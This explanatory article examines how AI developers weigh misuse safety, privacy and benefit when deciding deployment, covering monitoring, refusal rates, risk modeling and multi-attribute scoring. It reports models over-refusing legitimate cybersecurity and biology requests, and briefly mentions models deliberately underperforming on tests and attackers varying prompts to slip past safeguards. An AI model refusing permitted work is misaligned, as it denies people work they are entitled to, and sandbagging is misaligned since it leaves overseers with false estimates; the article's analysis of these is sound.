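# Representing uncertainty about AI deployment when safety criteria conflict

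## What a deployment decision has to weigh

A deployment decision is the choice of whether to make an AI system available, to whom and on what conditions. The company that built the system usually decides, though regulators and large customers may have a say. If the system is released, some people may use it for attacks, and the company may learn things its users would rather keep private. Withholding the system also does harm, because doctors, programmers and researchers then work without it. Nobody knows beforehand how large these harms will be, and a measure that reduces one often increases another.

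Decision theory, risk analysis and economics offer several ways to set out such a choice, such as models of how probable each harm is, scores that combine several kinds of good and bad, fixed limits on risk, and money values for harm. Most were developed for other technologies, and how well they suit AI is uncertain. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reviews how ordinary risk management applies to the most capable general-purpose AI systems. It concludes that the standard techniques for choosing between deployment, delay and restriction when objectives compete remain largely untested on these systems.

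### Basic terms

An *option* is an action the decision-maker can take, such as releasing the system to everyone or only to vetted users. A *state* is one way the unknown facts may turn out. For example, amateurs may or may not be able to cause serious harm easily with the system. The option and the state together determine the *outcome*, which is what happens. If the company releases the system to everyone and misuse proves easy, the outcome includes attacks that would otherwise have failed. A *criterion* is one respect in which people judge outcomes, such as misuse harm, privacy or benefit.

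*Probability* is a number from 0 to 1 for how likely a state is. *Utility* is a number for how good an outcome is to the decision-maker, on a scale where equal differences count equally. An even chance of 0.2 or 0.4 is therefore as good as a certain 0.3, which is why utilities can be averaged. The *expected utility* of an option is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose an option has utility 0.9 if misuse stays hard and 0.0 if it proves easy, and the probability that it proves easy is 0.2. Its expected utility is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.0 = 0.72. Someone who goes by expected utility would choose this option over a certain 0.70 but not over a certain 0.75.

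"Risk" has two standard meanings, and people switch between them. Ziosi and colleagues point out that ISO 31000, the general standard for risk management, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, gains included, whereas the safety guide ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines it as the probability and severity of harm to people. Under the narrower definition, a system's benefits are not part of its risk, so decision-makers have to weigh them separately.

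### Monitoring against privacy

A single request often looks harmless when a long series of them would not. Anthropic's help page *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards. Espionage and extortion campaigns may also be detectable only when software can analyze many requests together. Anthropic therefore began keeping all prompts and answers from its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for 30 days, starting on June 9, 2026. The rule covered business customers to whom Anthropic had previously promised that it would keep nothing. Staff could read a conversation only through a controlled process, such as after an automated flag, and every access was recorded in a log that reviewers could not alter.

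Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reported that the data retention requirement had kept banks, healthcare providers and law firms from adopting the models, because storing the data would break privacy rules they must follow, and that Microsoft had restricted its internal use. OpenAI likewise said in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that such a requirement conflicts with many organisations' security obligations or their commitments to the people they serve.

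A case from Florida shows how safety and privacy can conflict. According to *AI är inte din vän*, an article in the Swedish business paper Dagens PS, police arrested a woman on September 30 after Anthropic's automated system flagged chats about planning a mass shooting at a police station and an employee judged the threat credible. The sheriff said she had used the chatbot as a diary. If the report is right, monitoring may have saved lives, but it required a stranger to read someone's diary. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that monitoring can also identify vulnerable users whom the system may harm psychologically. More privacy can therefore make those users less safe.

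Both companies are trying to reduce the conflict through technical changes. OpenAI's system, which early customers were testing in August 2026, automatically compares related requests and sends the company a signal about the type of activity, without the text of the requests. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, its announcement of the next version, Anthropic promised a system that keeps the monitoring data in cloud storage the customer controls. Until that system is ready, eligible customers may use the model with no data retention. Anthropic has accepted less detection in exchange for more privacy, although filters still check each request as it arrives. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, its list of the models under the policy, still gives 30 days of retention as the default and lets the company withdraw the exemption, for example in response to misuse.

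Better technique could explain such a change, but so could competition. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a study of how to give cyber defenders privileged access to AI, describes encryption methods that would allow monitoring without decrypting a customer's data. It also warns that rival developers have a commercial reason to monitor less than each other, since customers may prefer the developer that watches them least.

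### Refusing attackers against helping everyone else

Refusing requests can prevent misuse, but it also turns away legitimate users. Some of them defend against attacks, so refusals can reduce safety as well as other benefits. The conflict is especially sharp in biology, where making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it is meant to protect against. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked and sent to a weaker model instead. Anthropic knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but it judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic and that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model for everybody by weeks or months.

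Refusals affected people whose work had little to do with weapons. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026), a test from the month before Anthropic revised the filter, recorded refusals on preclinical exam questions for medical students and on routine descriptions of inherited metabolic diseases. External testing could not establish whether the filter Anthropic had described caused them. The August revision reduced switches to the weaker model by about 85 per cent in Anthropic's own testing, but virology, toxicology and molecular design remained unavailable.

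*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 2,390 cybersecurity prompts that students had written while defending live systems in a national competition in the United States. Every prompt was legitimate, so every refusal was a mistake. The models refused 12.2 per cent of prompts overall, but 34.3 per cent of requests about analysing malware and 43.8 per cent of those about hardening a system against attack. They refused 30.5 per cent of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", against 11.2 per cent of the rest. Students who said they had authorisation were refused more often than those who did not, at 21.8 against 11.6 per cent, perhaps because attackers often make the same claim. The models date from 2024, and the count includes vague answers as well as flat refusals, so the percentages should not be applied to current systems. The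 study also included no attackers, so it measures the burden of refusals on defenders but not the harm that refusals prevent.

Probably less of this conflict is unavoidable than the raw refusal rates suggest. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) found that filters react to the wording of a request rather than to the biology behind it, so a routine task with a suspicious keyword may be refused while a hazard concealed in a protein structure file gets through. A better filter could block more dangerous requests and also refuse fewer harmless ones. *BioTIER* (2026), a comparison of 52 models, likewise concluded that more refusals on dangerous biology need not bring more refusals on harmless biology. But false alarms can also fall because a company decides to allow more. Anthropic says that the cybersecurity filters on Fable 5.1 raise 60 per cent fewer false alarms than before, partly because it now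 allows users to search for software vulnerabilities. Attackers search for vulnerabilities too, so that part of the reduction comes from a change in what is allowed rather than from sorting requests more accurately.

### An invented example

Amazon Web Services' *RAIRC04-BP02 Consider trade-offs between release criteria* advises developers to chart which release criteria conflict and to record how they resolved each conflict. The chart below is an example for an invented system, with invented numbers.

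A company has finished a model and must choose one of three ways to release it. Under open release (A), anyone may use the model, with no monitoring or filters. Under monitored and filtered release (B), anyone may use it, but the company stores and scans conversations and blocks dangerous requests. Under release to vetted users (C), the company gives access only to people who have proved who they are and what they need the model for. The company does not know whether misuse will prove easy or stay hard, and *p* is the probability that it proves easy. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

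| Option | Misuse safety, if misuse stays hard | Misuse safety, if misuse proves easy | Privacy | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: open release | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| B: monitored and filtered release | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| C: release to vetted users | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Within a column, equal differences in score represent equal differences in value, as with utilities. Scores in different columns cannot be compared yet. A privacy score of 0.9 and a misuse safety score of 0.9 are each close to the top of their own scale, but they may not be worth the same. The example also simplifies by keeping privacy and benefit the same in both states, though a real wave of attacks would hurt them too. Real companies can also choose more than one option. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are a single model with two levels of safeguards. Fable 5.1 is on general release and Mythos 5.1 is for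 vetted organisations, which is roughly like choosing both B and C.

The least controversial way to compare options is *Pareto dominance*. One option Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Nobody who cares about these criteria, and only these, has a reason to pick a dominated option, whatever importance they attach to each. In the example the test eliminates nothing:

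- A against B: A is better on privacy (0.9 to 0.4) and benefit (1.0 to 0.8), B on misuse safety in both states.
- A against C: A is better on privacy (0.9 to 0.6) and benefit (1.0 to 0.3), C on misuse safety in both states.
- B against C: B is better on benefit (0.8 to 0.3), C on privacy (0.6 to 0.4) and on misuse safety in both states.

Knowing *p* would not change the result of any of the three comparisons above. Expected misuse safety across the two states is 0.9 − 0.9*p* for A, 0.95 − 0.35*p* for B and 1.0 − 0.1*p* for C, so the order is C, then B, then A for every *p* from 0 to 1. The sizes of the gaps do depend on *p*. For example, B's lead over A is 0.05 if misuse is certain to stay hard and 0.60 if it is certain to prove easy.

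Dominance is still useful for ruling out options. Suppose the company found a way to monitor that raised B's privacy score from 0.4 to 0.7 and changed nothing else, which is roughly what OpenAI and Anthropic hope for from their new systems. The improved B would dominate the old one, so the company could drop the old one without arguing about what privacy is worth. The improved B would still not dominate A or be dominated by C. Technical progress can remove bad options in this way, but the company would need something other than dominance to choose among the better ones that remain.

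### Facts, values and scales

People who look at the same table and choose differently may disagree about the facts, about how much each criterion counts, or about whether the criteria share a scale. In practice, people mix these up. For example, "The risk of open release is too high" can mean that *p* is large, or that *p* is small but even a small chance of an attack outweighs a good deal of privacy and benefit.

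Uncertainty about facts is uncertainty about *p* and about whether the scores describe the outcomes correctly. Tests, incident records and expert judgement provide evidence about both, though sometimes only a little.

Uncertainty about values remains even when people agree on the facts. Suppose everyone agrees that *p* is 0.2. Expected misuse safety is then 0.72 for A, 0.88 for B and 0.98 for C. Moving from A to B raises expected misuse safety by 0.16 but lowers privacy by 0.5 and benefit by 0.2. Whether that is a good exchange depends on the weight of each criterion, meaning how much a change from 0 to 1 on it counts in a combined score. Further experiments on the model would not determine the weights. A person may be unsure of them, and two people who are each sure may disagree.

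Anyone looking for the right weights assumes that they exist. Uncertainty about scale is doubt about whether they do. Values are *incommensurable* if they have no common scale on which amounts of each can be compared. Ziosi and colleagues list economic losses from cyberattacks, physical injury, the slow erosion of trust and violations of rights among the harms of advanced AI, and note that these "may seem incommensurable" when someone tries to add them up. They leave open whether these harms really are incommensurable, and whether one unacceptable risk should be enough to make the whole system unacceptable.

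The dispute over data retention shows why it is useful to keep the three separate. How much misuse a system misses when it sees only one request at a time is a question of fact. As evidence, Anthropic said, according to Willing, that some attempted misuse involved stolen credentials of business customers and was hard to detect without monitoring traffic. How much confidentiality a firm should give up for better detection is a question of value. A hospital with a legal duty of confidence may reject that framing and hold that it must not trade the confidentiality of its patients' records for security at all. Anthropic reported that the more than 100 firms it consulted generally understood the safety value of retention. Many still found the models difficult to use on those terms, so better evidence about misuse would not have been enough to persuade them.

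## Estimating the probability and size of each harm

The invented example gave values for *p* and the misuse scores, but a real company has to estimate them. Nuclear engineers and insurers have long made such estimates, and much of their work rests on a definition that Stanley Kaplan and B. John Garrick published in 1981. They defined risk as the answers to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and how bad would it be?

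Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, apply this definition to AI and argue that AI companies mostly measure capabilities instead. A capability test shows what a system can do, such as find flaws in software. That ability is a *hazard*, a possible source of harm, but the test doesn't show how many attacks will follow or how much harm they will do. A system that writes excellent malware may add little harm if criminals can't access it or already have equally good tools. In the risk management process that Ziosi and colleagues follow, analysts estimate likelihood and severity before anyone judges whether the risk is acceptable.

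### The risk equation

SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, published a method for such estimates in December 2025. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate risk as the product of three terms: how often somebody starts a harmful sequence of events, the probability that the sequence runs to its end, and the harm it then causes. For deliberate misuse they split the frequency into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes, because AI may draw in new attackers or let existing ones work faster. This gives:

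*expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × harm per success*

Suppose 100 criminal groups each make 5 attempts a year, 2 per cent of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $10 million. The expected damage is 100 × 5 × 0.02 × $10 million = $100 million a year. If AI lets each group make 6 attempts and raises the success rate to 3 per cent, the expected damage rises to 100 × 6 × 0.03 × $10 million = $180 million a year. The extra $80 million is the *marginal risk* from AI. *Uplift* is the increase in an attacker's success, speed or reach caused by the AI system. Here, AI leads to 1.2 times as many attempts, each 1.5 times as likely to succeed, so the expected damage is 1.2 × 1.5 = 1.8 times as large.

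These figures can supply the misuse scores for the three release options. If open release (A) adds $80 million of damage a year when misuse proves easy, and the misuse safety scale runs evenly from 0 at that level to 1 at no added damage, then the score of 0.6 for monitored and filtered release (B) stands for $32 million, and the 0.9 for release to vetted users (C) stands for $8 million. If misuse stays hard, the added damage is $8 million for A, $4 million for B and nothing for C. With *p* at 0.2, the expected added damage is $22.4 million a year for A, $9.6 million for B and $1.6 million for C. These amounts include only money lost to cyberattacks. If people could also die, the company would need either a money value for deaths or a separate criterion for them.

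### Scenarios, trees and networks

Nobody can model every attack, so SaferAI's analysts begin by choosing a few that represent the rest. They describe each by who attacks, what they attack and how. For cyberattacks this produces 560 combinations, which the analysts narrow down based on past incidents, plausibility and how much they expect AI to help. They exclude, for example, amateurs attacking a well-guarded military target.

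The next step is to break each scenario into parts that somebody can estimate. The probability that an attack succeeds needs the most work, because an attack has many steps. Engineers use two kinds of diagram for this. An *event tree* starts with an initial event, such as a fraudulent email, and branches forward into the events that may follow. A *fault tree* starts with the bad outcome, such as a firm locked out of its own files, and works backward to the combinations of causes that could produce it. It joins causes with AND gates, where all of them have to occur, and OR gates, where one is enough.

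Suppose attackers can get into a firm by email fraud, which works 25 per cent of the time, or through a software flaw, which works 20 per cent of the time. If they try both and the outcomes are independent, they get in with probability 1 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.4. Once inside, they reach the valuable files in 25 per cent of cases, and in 20 per cent of those they do the damage. The overall probability is therefore 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.02, the 2 per cent used above. An AI system that doubled the success rate of email fraud to 50 per cent would raise the chance of getting in to 0.6 and the overall probability to 3 per cent. The overall probability rises by half rather than doubling because attackers could already get in through the software flaw and the later steps are no easier.

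SaferAI takes its steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 "tactics", such as gaining access or moving through a network. The analysts keep only the tactics whose failure would stop the attack. Murray and colleagues warn that splitting an attack into more steps can make experts' answers worse, even though each question is narrower. An expert asked simply whether a state's hackers would get in can draw on everything she knows about such cases, including methods the analysts never listed.

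*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, divides the risk differently, into attackers' capability, their willingness and the resulting damage. The main obstacle it identifies to making a destructive worm is the need for a rare kind of exploit that lets the worm spread through widely used software without anyone clicking on anything.

Trees become awkward when one cause affects several steps. A *Bayesian network* is a diagram in which each box stands for an uncertain quantity, and an arrow from one box to another means that the probabilities in the second depend on the value of the first. If an attacker's skill affects three steps, the analyst draws one box for skill with arrows to all three. New evidence about one box then changes the probabilities in the others. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and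 colleagues, 2026) also proposes Bayesian networks for this field.

SaferAI's version is simple. Each step depends on the step before it and on *B*, the AI system's score on a test (the bar means "given that"):

*P(attack succeeds) = P(step 1 | B) × P(step 2 | step 1 succeeds, B) × …*

A higher *B*, the strength of the AI, can raise every factor at once, so the network includes one shared cause. Analysts can use the network for little besides estimating the overall probability of success. Murray and colleagues set aside networks that use sets of probabilities instead of single ones, because these can require a lot of computation.

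### From test scores to attackers' success

To estimate what AI adds, the analysts first need a baseline without it. They take this from past attacks, mostly from years when criminals made little use of AI, and ask a specialist to review it. SaferAI tested whether such a review catches mistakes by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities in a ransomware model and rewriting the reasons to match. The reviewer knew only that some values might be false. He objected to all three, but only mildly to two of them. For example, SaferAI had raised the estimated chance that attackers could run their programs on a victim's machines from 50 to 85 per cent. He called this "probably a little high" and suggested 60. The review probably catches large errors, though this reviewer was more alert than most because he had been warned.

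The direct way to measure uplift is to have people attempt an attack with and without AI. Such studies are expensive, and new models soon make them out of date. A realistic trial of state espionage is not feasible. SaferAI therefore relies on benchmarks, standard sets of test tasks. It chose two of the more than 20 available for cybersecurity, Cybench, with 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, with 40 real software flaws. Neither tests how well a system deceives people, although several of the modelled attacks depend on deception.

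The analysts still have to turn a benchmark score into an attacker's chance of success. No data connect the two, so they ask experts to imagine an AI system that can reliably solve a given task and everything easier, but usually fails at anything harder. The experts then estimate how likely a certain kind of attacker using that system is to succeed at a certain step. Repeating the question for about five tasks of rising difficulty gives a rough curve from test score to probability. The analysts can then look up a new model's score on the curve without asking the experts again.

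Murray and colleagues used the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) for these questions. Each expert first makes estimates alone. The group then discusses them, each expert revises in private, and the organisers combine the revised estimates. Experts don't have to agree with each other or change their estimates. Every estimate has four parts: the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and how confident the expert is that the true value lies in that range. Letting experts choose the range and then state their confidence in it is supposed to reduce overconfidence.

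### Replacing single numbers with distributions

The $180 million figure comes from treating every input as known. SaferAI instead fits a probability distribution to each expert's range and best guess. For quantities such as damage, it uses a distribution with mean (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6, where *a* and *b* are the ends of the fitted range and *m* is the most likely value. If damage per attack is most likely $10 million but could range from $4 million to $40 million, the mean is (4 + 4 × 10 + 40)/6 = $14 million. Multiplying best guesses would understate the expected damage here because the range extends further above the best guess than below it.

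A *Monte Carlo simulation* then combines the distributions. It draws one value for each input, calculates the annual damage, and repeats this many times to estimate how probable each level of damage is. In each run, SaferAI takes all the values from a single expert. An expert who is pessimistic about one step may also be pessimistic about the next, and mixing experts within a run would hide that correlation.

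A version simple enough to calculate by hand shows the effect. Suppose the average damage per success is $5 million with 90 per cent probability and $55 million with 10 per cent, which gives a mean of $10 million. Without AI, groups make 5 attempts a year, and the success rate is equally likely to be 1 or 3 per cent. With AI, both quantities are more uncertain. Groups are equally likely to make 3 or 9 attempts a year, and the success rate is equally likely to be 1 or 5 per cent. The means with AI are 6 attempts and 3 per cent, as before.

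| Case | Mean annual damage | Chance of more than $200 million | Chance of more than $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | $100 million | 10% | 0% |
| With AI, inputs independent | $180 million | 30% | 2.5% |
| With AI, attempts high exactly when success is high | $240 million | 50% | 5% |

Adding AI raises the mean by 80 per cent, but it makes damage above $200 million three times as likely and damage above $1 billion possible. The last row keeps the same input distributions as the row above but makes the attempts and the success rate move together, as they would if criminals tried more often when crime paid better. This link, which SaferAI's models leave out, adds $60 million to the mean and doubles the chance of the worst outcomes.

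The table shows uncertainty about averages. Damage also varies from one attack to the next, and rare disasters can account for much of the total. Suppose one successful attack in a thousand costs $5 billion and the rest cost about $5 million each. The average is still $10 million, and the $5 billion attacks account for half of it. With 18 successes a year, an attack that large happens about once in 56 years, so a firm with 20 years of records would probably have no record of one. Murray and colleagues accept that their method probably underestimates risks of this kind and recommend modelling the extremes separately.

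### What the cyber study found

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from amateur email fraud to espionage by the most capable states. It measured all harm in dollars, including harm from attacks on power and water systems that could kill people. Nine of the 43 experts approached took part, and they estimated only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. Each expert had to give 50 best guesses, with ranges and reasons, and then revise them. SaferAI reported in *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* that assessing one scenario costs $10,000 and takes eight weeks.

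For the other scenarios the team used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in place of the experts. It answered as five invented specialists with different backgrounds, and a human expert checked the answers for implausible values. On the ransomware scenario, its probabilities were within 6 per cent of the nine human experts' on average and never more than 15 per cent away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were often lower than theirs, by as much as 70 per cent. Because the equation multiplies these quantities, three estimates that were each 70 per cent too low would reduce the total to less than 3 per cent of its original value. In places, the human experts expected an increase in total risk more than ten times as large as the model's estimate.

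The human experts were not consistent either. One expert's figure for attackers with AI was a third of the baseline without it. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's, as people who take disagreement seriously perhaps should. The correlation averaged 0.38 but ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, so some took far more account of disagreement than others.

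In seven of the nine scenarios, the expected damage was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI, and higher still with a hypothetical system that could solve all the tasks in both benchmarks. In some scenarios the increase came mostly from more attackers, and in others from attacks that were more damaging or more likely to succeed.

The exceptions were espionage and ransomware against large firms, where the October 2025 systems appeared to lower the damage. The language model's reasoning was that AI tools of the time would slow skilled attackers down or mislead them. That may have been true, but the team found that at least part of the drop came from the estimating procedure. The baseline ranges had long upper tails, and the language model tended to replace them with narrower, more even ones, which lowers the mean even if the attack is unchanged.

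The same estimator supplied the figures for eight of the nine scenarios, and its estimates were low in the one scenario where people checked them. It sometimes gave a lower estimate of uplift for a system that could solve a harder task, despite being told that such a system could also solve the easier ones. Unlike the experts' uncertainty, its uncertainty did not grow with the AI's ability. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but they think the results can already help with comparisons, such as which defences to improve first.

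### Bands instead of exact numbers

With disagreements this large, it may seem more honest to give ranges. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, have assessors place each scenario in a band of severity, from 1 to 6, and a band of likelihood, from 0 to 8. A table converts each pair into a risk level from 0 to 9. To judge likelihood, assessors use a shorter chain than SaferAI's:

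*P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse)*

If the three factors in a scenario's probability are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.02, their product is 0.0018. If the last factor is 0.05 instead, the product is 0.0045. Both would fall inside a band from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, so the assessors would not need to argue over the difference. They then review each scenario against a list of ways harm can spread or grow, and count the scenarios in each cell of a grid of severity and likelihood. Touzet and colleagues note that the British government's National Risk Register uses a similar grid to compare threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks.

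Bands are quick to use, and they cover harms that nobody knows how to measure precisely. They are less useful for choosing between release options. The rise from $100 million to $180 million might not change the risk level, and a filter that halved the danger could appear to have no effect. Risk levels also can't be added together. Ten scenarios at a low level may together be as bad as one at a higher level, and counting the scenarios draws attention to this but doesn't give a total. A company with a hundred scenarios could sensibly use bands to decide which ones to analyze with a model like SaferAI's.

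### Several harms at once

The methods described so far estimate one harm at a time. A company deciding on a release also needs to know how likely the harms are to occur together. For each option, it needs a *joint distribution*, which gives the probability of every combination of outcomes.

The invented example held privacy fixed, but under option B the company stores conversations, which thieves might steal. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that misuse proves easy and a 10 per cent chance of a theft. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 2 per cent (0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02). But the AI tools that make attacks easy may also let thieves into the store. If theft happens only when misuse is easy, the chance of both is 10 per cent, five times as high, even though the two separate estimates are the same.

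How the harms are related matters if two failures together are worse than the sum of each alone, for example because the same staff have to deal with both. It also matters for estimating how likely the total harm is to exceed some limit. It makes no difference to a company that only adds up average harms, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages.

Some problems can affect every estimate. Testers may not have tried hard enough to bring out a system's abilities, or the system may have deliberately performed below its ability. Murray and colleagues point out that either problem would make all the risk models' estimates too low, and they expect the probability of this error to outweigh every other input. Building more scenarios on the same test results does not protect against it.

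Safeguards also affect several harms at once. Storing conversations makes misuse easier to detect, creates data that could be stolen and drives away customers with strict privacy duties. A Bayesian network could show this with one box for storage and arrows to all three effects, so the company could compare the results with storage on and off. SaferAI's cyber models have no such box. SaferAI assumed that attackers have full use of the system, because criminals had repeatedly got around safeguards, and measured only economic damage. It also does not claim that its method works for harms such as bias or lost jobs. Estimates for the privacy and benefit columns would have to come from elsewhere.

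When analysts know that two quantities move together but not why, they can use a *copula*, a function that links their distributions without changing either one. SaferAI decided against using copulas because experts would then have to estimate the strength of each link, and poor estimates might do more harm than leaving the links out. But leaving them out is also a strong assumption, because one link changed the results in the table above substantially.

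### Objections and replies

SaferAI has not yet compared its models with real incidents. It defends its approach in *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* by arguing that nuclear safety began in the same way. In 1975 the American nuclear regulator published WASH-1400, the first systematic estimate of the probability of reactor accidents. Critics attacked the numbers, and in 1979 the regulator partly withdrew its support. But the study had found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the major failures regulators worried about, and the Three Mile Island accident that year began with such events. This history is a good argument for building models before their overall risk estimates are reliable. It is a weaker reason to expect the estimates for AI to become reliable, because AI systems change faster than reactors and may try to defeat their safety analysis.

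SaferAI wants to test the models by publishing predictions before studies that compare attackers with and without AI. Its ransomware model also predicts a clear rise in attacks per group once AI systems can solve all of BountyBench, which security firms should be able to observe. The absence of a rise would count strongly against the model, but the cause of any rise would be harder to establish because AI systems and criminal habits change at the same time.

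Missing scenarios are harder to deal with. SaferAI selects attacks partly because they have happened before, and argues that new kinds will make up a small share of the risk over the next twelve months. If AI changes crime faster than that, the models will leave out important attacks. Attacks that analysts can imagine but nobody has tried are also hard to model, because their baseline is zero and multiplying it cannot give the risk with AI. Nine narrow scenarios also do not add up to the total risk of releasing a system, which is what the company wants to know.

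In the online discussion of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a commenter pointed out that people adapt. Profitable attacks attract more attackers, victims who lose money improve their defences, and governments may step in if the damage grows. Defenders can use the same AI to find flaws in their own software, so wide release might even reduce the damage. A model that multiplies fixed numbers leaves out these reactions. The commenter suggested showing experts the actual system and asking them directly how much damage they expect in a year, since they would take them into account.

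SaferAI's researchers agreed that the models' biggest weakness was probably that they are static, but doubted that the direct question would do better. Experts had told them that narrow questions were easier to answer, and studies from the 1980s and 1990s had found that breaking a quantity into parts gives better estimates. People who answer one broad question may also be imagining quite different attacks from one another. The commenter was unpersuaded, arguing that if experts agree on every step and still disagree about the total, the organisers have only moved the disagreement into a model they built themselves. The researchers would like to ask both kinds of question and use the broad answers to correct the detailed ones, but have lacked the time and money. That comparison would be more informative than further argument, because the old studies did not involve opponents who adapt.

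A figure such as $22.4 million looks exact, and a decision-maker may forget that two reasonable sets of estimators can differ tenfold. SaferAI responds that published numbers let critics find the exact input they dispute, which a phrase like "significant risk" does not. If every damage figure in the example were ten times too low, C would still be the safest option and A the most dangerous, in the same proportions. But moving from A to B would then prevent $128 million of expected damage a year instead of $12.8 million, and a company unwilling to accept the loss of privacy to prevent the smaller amount might accept it to prevent the larger.

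## Combining the criteria into one score

Even if a company knew exactly how much damage each release option would cause, it would still have to decide how much privacy and benefit to give up to prevent that damage. *Multi-attribute utility theory* expresses that judgement in numbers. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa gave the theory its standard form in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. They combine each outcome's scores on all the criteria into a single utility, and the best option is the one with the highest expected utility.

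### The additive score

The simplest way to combine the scores is to multiply each by a weight and add the results:

*u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + k₃u₃*

Here *u₁*, *u₂* and *u₃* are the scores for misuse safety, privacy and benefit, and the weights *k₁*, *k₂* and *k₃* add up to 1. When *p* is 0.2, expected misuse safety is 0.72 for open release (A), 0.88 for monitored and filtered release (B) and 0.98 for release to vetted users (C). If the weights are 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, B scores 0.7 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.816.

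| Weights (misuse safety / privacy / benefit) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 / 0.1 / 0.2 | 0.794 | 0.816 | 0.806 |
| 0.5 / 0.2 / 0.3 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.70 |

With the first set of weights, B scores highest and A lowest, while with the second, A scores highest and C lowest. Both sets give misuse safety more weight than benefit, and benefit more weight than privacy. Two directors could therefore agree on *p* and the order of importance and still choose different releases.

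A set of weights also fixes the trade-off rates. Anyone who adopts the first set accepts that one unit of misuse safety is worth 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5 units of benefit, or 7 units of privacy. Moving from A to B gains 0.16 of misuse safety, which adds 0.112 to the combined score. It also loses 0.5 of privacy, which subtracts 0.05, and 0.2 of benefit, which subtracts 0.04, so B comes out ahead by 0.022. Under the second set, the same gain is worth 0.08 and the losses total 0.16, so A comes out ahead by 0.08.

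People often find it hard to say whether 0.7 is the right weight, but they can say whether they'd accept a particular exchange. A director who proposes the first set of weights should be willing to cut benefit from 0.8 to 0.45 to raise misuse safety by 0.1. If she wouldn't accept that exchange, the weights don't describe her preferences.

### Weights and ranges

A weight is meaningful only relative to the range of its scale. In the example, a misuse safety score of 0 stands for $80 million of added damage a year and 1 stands for none. Suppose the analysts redraw the scale so that 0 stands for $160 million, to leave room for worse systems. The expected damage from each option doesn't change, but the misuse safety scores rise to 0.86 for A, 0.94 for B and 0.99 for C. If the company keeps the weights at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, A now has the highest combined score.

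The analysts could also score each criterion from 0 for the worst of the three options to 1 for the best. The British Government Analysis Function, in *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), calls this a local scale, as opposed to a global scale, whose ends do not depend on the options. On the local scale, the same weights favour C.

| Scale, with weights 0.7 / 0.1 / 0.2 throughout | A | B | C |
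|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse safety of 0 means $80 million a year | 0.794 | 0.816 | 0.806 |
| Misuse safety of 0 means $160 million a year | 0.892 | 0.858 | 0.813 |
| On every criterion, 0 is the worst option and 1 the best | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.74 |

The second and third rows are wrong because they keep the same weights after the scales change. On the $160 million scale, going from 0 to 1 prevents twice as much damage as before, so it should count for twice as much relative to privacy and benefit. Weights of about 0.82, 0.06 and 0.12 do this, and they put B first again. A statement like "safety is 70 per cent of our decision" therefore has no definite meaning until somebody specifies the ends of the safety scale.

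*Swing weighting* is a way of asking for weights that keeps the ranges in view. For the company it would go as follows:

1. Imagine a release that scores 0 on every criterion, and say what 0 and 1 stand for on each.
2. Choose the criterion on which a rise (or "swing") from 0 to 1 would be the greatest improvement, and give that swing 100 points. Suppose this is misuse safety.
3. Compare the other swings with it. A director who thinks the swing in benefit is worth 60 per cent as much, and the swing in privacy 40 per cent, gives them 60 and 40 points.
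4. Divide by the total of 200, which gives weights of 0.5 for misuse safety, 0.2 for privacy and 0.3 for benefit.
5. Check some of the exchanges that the weights imply, and go back if any seems wrong.

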